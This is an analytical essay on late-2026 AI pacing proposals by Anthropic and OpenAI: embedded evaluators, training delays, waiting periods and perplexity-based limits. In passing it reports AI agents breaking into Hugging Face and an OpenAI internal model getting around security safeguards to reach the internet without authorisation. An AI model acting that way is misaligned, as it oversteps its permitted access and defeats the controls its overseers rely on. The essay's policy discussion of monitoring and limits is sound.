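On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which combined an attack on OpenAI with an admission and a concession. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared the agents that broke into Hugging Face to a fanatically devoted collective. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, partly because it had failed to filter out some broken training environments.

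His plan had three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers and governments in democratic countries would then coordinate the pace of AI, and he wanted an antitrust exemption to allow this. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a speed limit modelled on the SALT arms-control agreements. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Infobae objected that this commitment only let other people watch what Anthropic was doing, and that every measure to slow AI down still depended on somebody else.

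The commitment to evaluators nevertheless fits Osgood's method quite well, because it was limited, others could check it, and it didn't depend on a response. Altman soon wrote that he agreed on the need for pacing and that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but offered no concession of his own. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

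OpenAI's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's concession. Harsh criticism of OpenAI's conduct didn't prevent it, since OpenAI made the promise just after its rival had used OpenAI's most embarrassing failure as its main example. But in October both companies were still trying to keep strict control of what evaluators could publish, and OpenAI later gave its evaluators much narrower access than Anthropic gave METR.

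President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Altman, lobbying for his rival's proposal on this point, responded that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

A dispute also arose in September over credit for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids move. Alberto considered the result the best evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their lead over other developers. Results like this make it harder to slow down, because they show how much prestige a company could lose by finishing second. The dispute doesn't seem to have affected either company's commitment to evaluators.

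Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model, Lotz reported, got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause was a larger sacrifice than admitting evaluators, but it was not a reply to Amodei, and OpenAI didn't present it at the time as the first move in an exchange. Stopping after an accident shows that a company takes accidents seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the company would stop before one.

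On 29 September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman described it as a promise to establish common safety standards. Both their companies could cite the accord, but it was voluntary and did not limit the speed of AI development.

Within days Altman criticised Anthropic again. He said he was very uncomfortable with people who ascribed religious force to AI models or surrendered human judgement to them, and he called this a safety issue. In *‘Having Their Say’ in AI. Altman, AI Researchers & Big Tech*, Parekh (2026) connected the remark to reports that an Anthropic co-founder had met religious leaders to discuss whether AI models might be conscious.

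### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures showing how well the company's models predict text. Rivals would normally have had to guess these figures. Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure to set common limits.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure progress they test the model on text that they have kept out of its training. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

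log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
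| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Major new abilities, of an unknown kind |

The perplexity figures are correct only if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do. Pachocki stressed that nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He thought AI might make discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, in a rush like the one OpenAI had just seen in mathematics. He also thought safety research would probably not keep up.

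He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misconduct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he proposed no figure for the first limit and no date.

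A limit on perplexity could stop a dangerous model from being completed, because a developer can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before it knows what the finished model can do. The limit would also apply whether people or AI systems came up with the improvement. Limits on computing power would miss better methods that get more out of the same chips. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus making this point in a personal capacity.

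Perplexity doesn't reflect most of what happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledged. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph although they are almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the measure would have been more useful in 2026 than in the years before.

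Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, but one company's software splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.8, the second's is 1.0, because the same total (200) is divided among fewer tokens. Dividing by bytes instead gives both models 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit for comparisons between companies. The companies would still need to agree on a set of test texts that none of their models had trained on.

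The score also can't fall below an unknown floor, because some text is unpredictable. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.5, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 covers 23% of the remaining distance. If it is 0.65, the same drop covers 55%. Regulators who assumed that equal drops in the score meant equal progress could badly underestimate later drops.

OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat them, and code is only part of what a model needs to predict. The test set is fairly small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the way OpenAI measured its models might explain the shape of the graph. A binding limit would also give a developer close to it a reason to choose training data that made its official score look worse while its model became more capable in other ways.

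Microsoft responded with its own result on OpenAI's test. Suleyman reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft used the same test and split text into tokens in the same way. But Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner and could get access to the test, so its response is little evidence of whether a hostile competitor would do the same.

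As far as is publicly known, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not published comparable scores by 4 December. Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Google's position was otherwise unclear. Hassabis had supported pacing in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. No delay by Google comparable to Anthropic's was publicly known.

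Anthropic had a legal excuse for not publishing its scores, because until 14 December it was in the quiet period after its share listing, when companies restrict what they say. Mowshowitz added that investors might ask why the prospectus had left out a number that Anthropic now considered important. He accepted that Anthropic might have to wait, but he wanted it to publish its scores eventually, or explain its objections and name a specific alternative. Nathan Calvin of Encode suspected that similar figures were already in the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic, though he had no inside knowledge.

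### The two statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which mostly described what Anthropic was doing and what Congress should require. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit.

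| Measure | What it captures | What outsiders can check | Whom it might favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks | The start of one large training run | Little, except through METR's staff inside the company | Rivals |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to develop more capable ones | Little, since Anthropic decides which work is exempt | Rivals, slightly |
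| Anthropic's proposed legal wait of 60–90 days | The same use, at every frontier developer | More, if regulators can inspect the companies' records | Developers that rely less on AI to do their research |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Progress in pretraining | Trends over time, and comparisons where companies use the same test | Developers that improve their models mostly after pretraining |
| OpenAI's monitoring requirement | Whether people can follow what models are doing | Nothing until developers agree on a test | Developers whose models already reason in readable text |

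Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work fell short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

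METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Six weeks at that pace brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did before, so the sacrifice may be larger than it sounds. But Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, before pausing further general releases of frontier models. Its shares rose by 7–9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so we can't conclude from the rise that investors considered the delay harmless.

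Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to research that would make later models more capable, and exempts safety and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Gupta quotes him comparing it to a "control rod" in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

The comparison with a reactor fits because a fixed wait slows development more as development gets faster. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to develop each new model and can make no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by 43%. If AI later shortens the work to 30 days, the same waits would slow it by 32% and 75%. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. The real effect would be smaller, because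 researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic's voluntary rule is therefore mostly practice for the law it wants.

Such a law could hurt Anthropic more than most developers, because Claude already "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI development tasks. Large companies could most easily afford the law's other requirements, including risk assessments, audits and evaluators.

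Altman and Brockman gave perplexity the leading role in OpenAI's proposed thresholds, alongside other evaluations. They wanted the first threshold to focus on monitoring because models had become harder to monitor as they became more capable. This addresses a danger that a waiting period might miss, since ninety days of study achieves little if researchers can't tell what a model is doing. But OpenAI didn't propose a first limit, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also reported that the plan didn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

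It's hard to know whether perplexity limits would favour OpenAI. A common limit would stop OpenAI first if it has the best pretraining, but if Anthropic is ahead, OpenAI could catch up while Anthropic waited. OpenAI also has long experience of improving models through reasoning, which the limit would barely affect. Only the unpublished scores could answer the question, which is another reason for Anthropic and Google to release theirs.

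Altman admitted that supporting limits was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The admission makes his support slightly more believable than it would be from someone who had always wanted limits. The figures OpenAI had already published are much better evidence, because they gave competitors useful information and OpenAI couldn't take them back.

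### How the two sides responded to each other

Diario TI reported that Amodei's essay welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common measure of capability. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee who wants the two companies to trust each other more, complained that Amodei had dealt with this important disclosure in a single sentence and called this dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which relayed a Business Insider report on his letter. He also said he hoped Amodei and Altman would spend more time talking to each other.

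His complaint has some force. Zarkesh wrote in his letter that developers guard these figures closely and that OpenAI had released them with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Osgood's method depends on the other side noticing a concession, and a developer that gives away a secret and gets one sentence in return may not do it again. Still, one approving sentence is an acknowledgement. The quiet period may have limited what Amodei could say about Anthropic's own scores, but it would hardly have stopped him from thanking OpenAI more fully.

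Altman and Brockman's statement doesn't mention Anthropic, its training delay or its waiting period. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and cited their own September pause as a costly example. The two statements appeared only a few hours apart, so they may have finished writing theirs before reading Amodei's. Even so, if Amodei insulted OpenAI by giving it only one sentence, Anthropic could also complain about not being mentioned at all.

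Some critics think the exchange is a way for large companies to write rules that keep out smaller ones. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made this charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. That answers the accusation of bad faith, but sincere people can still propose rules that suit their company.

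Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, revived the charge after Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker reported his argument that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling officials who could block it. The second objection is a good one because a regulator that can stop a training run could misuse that power, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials may punish a company they dislike.

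The evidence on capture is mixed. The draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden many state laws, which would have helped every large developer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz doubted that passing it would have been better than passing no bill. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should usually be free to go further, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself probably wouldn't have added these points. A month earlier, Amodei had accepted some of Calvin's criticism of the draft, so outside pressure may have contributed to the change.

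Rules that look strict may be easy to satisfy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported mandatory risk reports but couldn't see how to stop a reluctant company from writing one that was technically complete but useless in practice. He had the same worry about testing and audits.

Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar replied the same day, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that some AI safety experts also considered the plan inadequate, though it was more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

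Casar and Sanders could make Amodei's proposal look like a reasonable compromise, but the experiments by Simpson and his co-authors give only weak support for this. The effect in those experiments came from radical tactics, and introducing a bill is a conventional one. The demand for a ban may still help in ordinary bargaining, because a company that fears a ban has more reason to accept a waiting period.

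### Reciprocation or competition over the rules

The timing shows that the companies weren't answering each other's concessions with larger ones. Anthropic disclosed the training delay in its prospectus on 26 October, four weeks before OpenAI published its perplexity figures, so the delay can't have been a response to them. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident of its own. By 4 December, OpenAI hadn't announced a waiting period and Anthropic hadn't published perplexity scores, so neither had adopted the other's main proposal.

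The September promises about embedded evaluators were reciprocal, although Anthropic has so far carried out its promise more fully. The 30 November statements were closer to parallel announcements. Each company described its own sacrifices and then recommended a rule based on what it was already doing. Anthropic had a waiting period and wanted a longer one made law, while OpenAI had published perplexity figures and wanted limits based on them.

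That is a fairly healthy kind of competition over the form of the rules. In 2025 and early 2026 the two companies argued about honesty, advertising and revenue. By the end of November they were arguing about how to measure progress and who should enforce a limit, and both accepted that developers should have to demonstrate better safeguards before going further. Their proposals are also compatible, since Congress could require a waiting period whenever a model's perplexity fell below an agreed level and use capability tests to catch improvements that perplexity misses.

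The disagreement about enforcement is more serious. Diario TI observed that OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role, while Anthropic wants a law. An agreement could start sooner, but private promises to delay training carry a serious antitrust risk, and a company that felt cheated could leave. A law would bind Google, Meta and xAI, which had offered much less by early December, but Congress would have to pass it over the objections of a president who had already rejected a slowdown.

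Anthropic could make the exchange more like the one Osgood described by publishing its own perplexity scores after the quiet period ends on 14 December, even if it still prefers another measure. OpenAI could adopt the 14-day wait, which would be a small burden. METR or another evaluator could check that both companies observe it.
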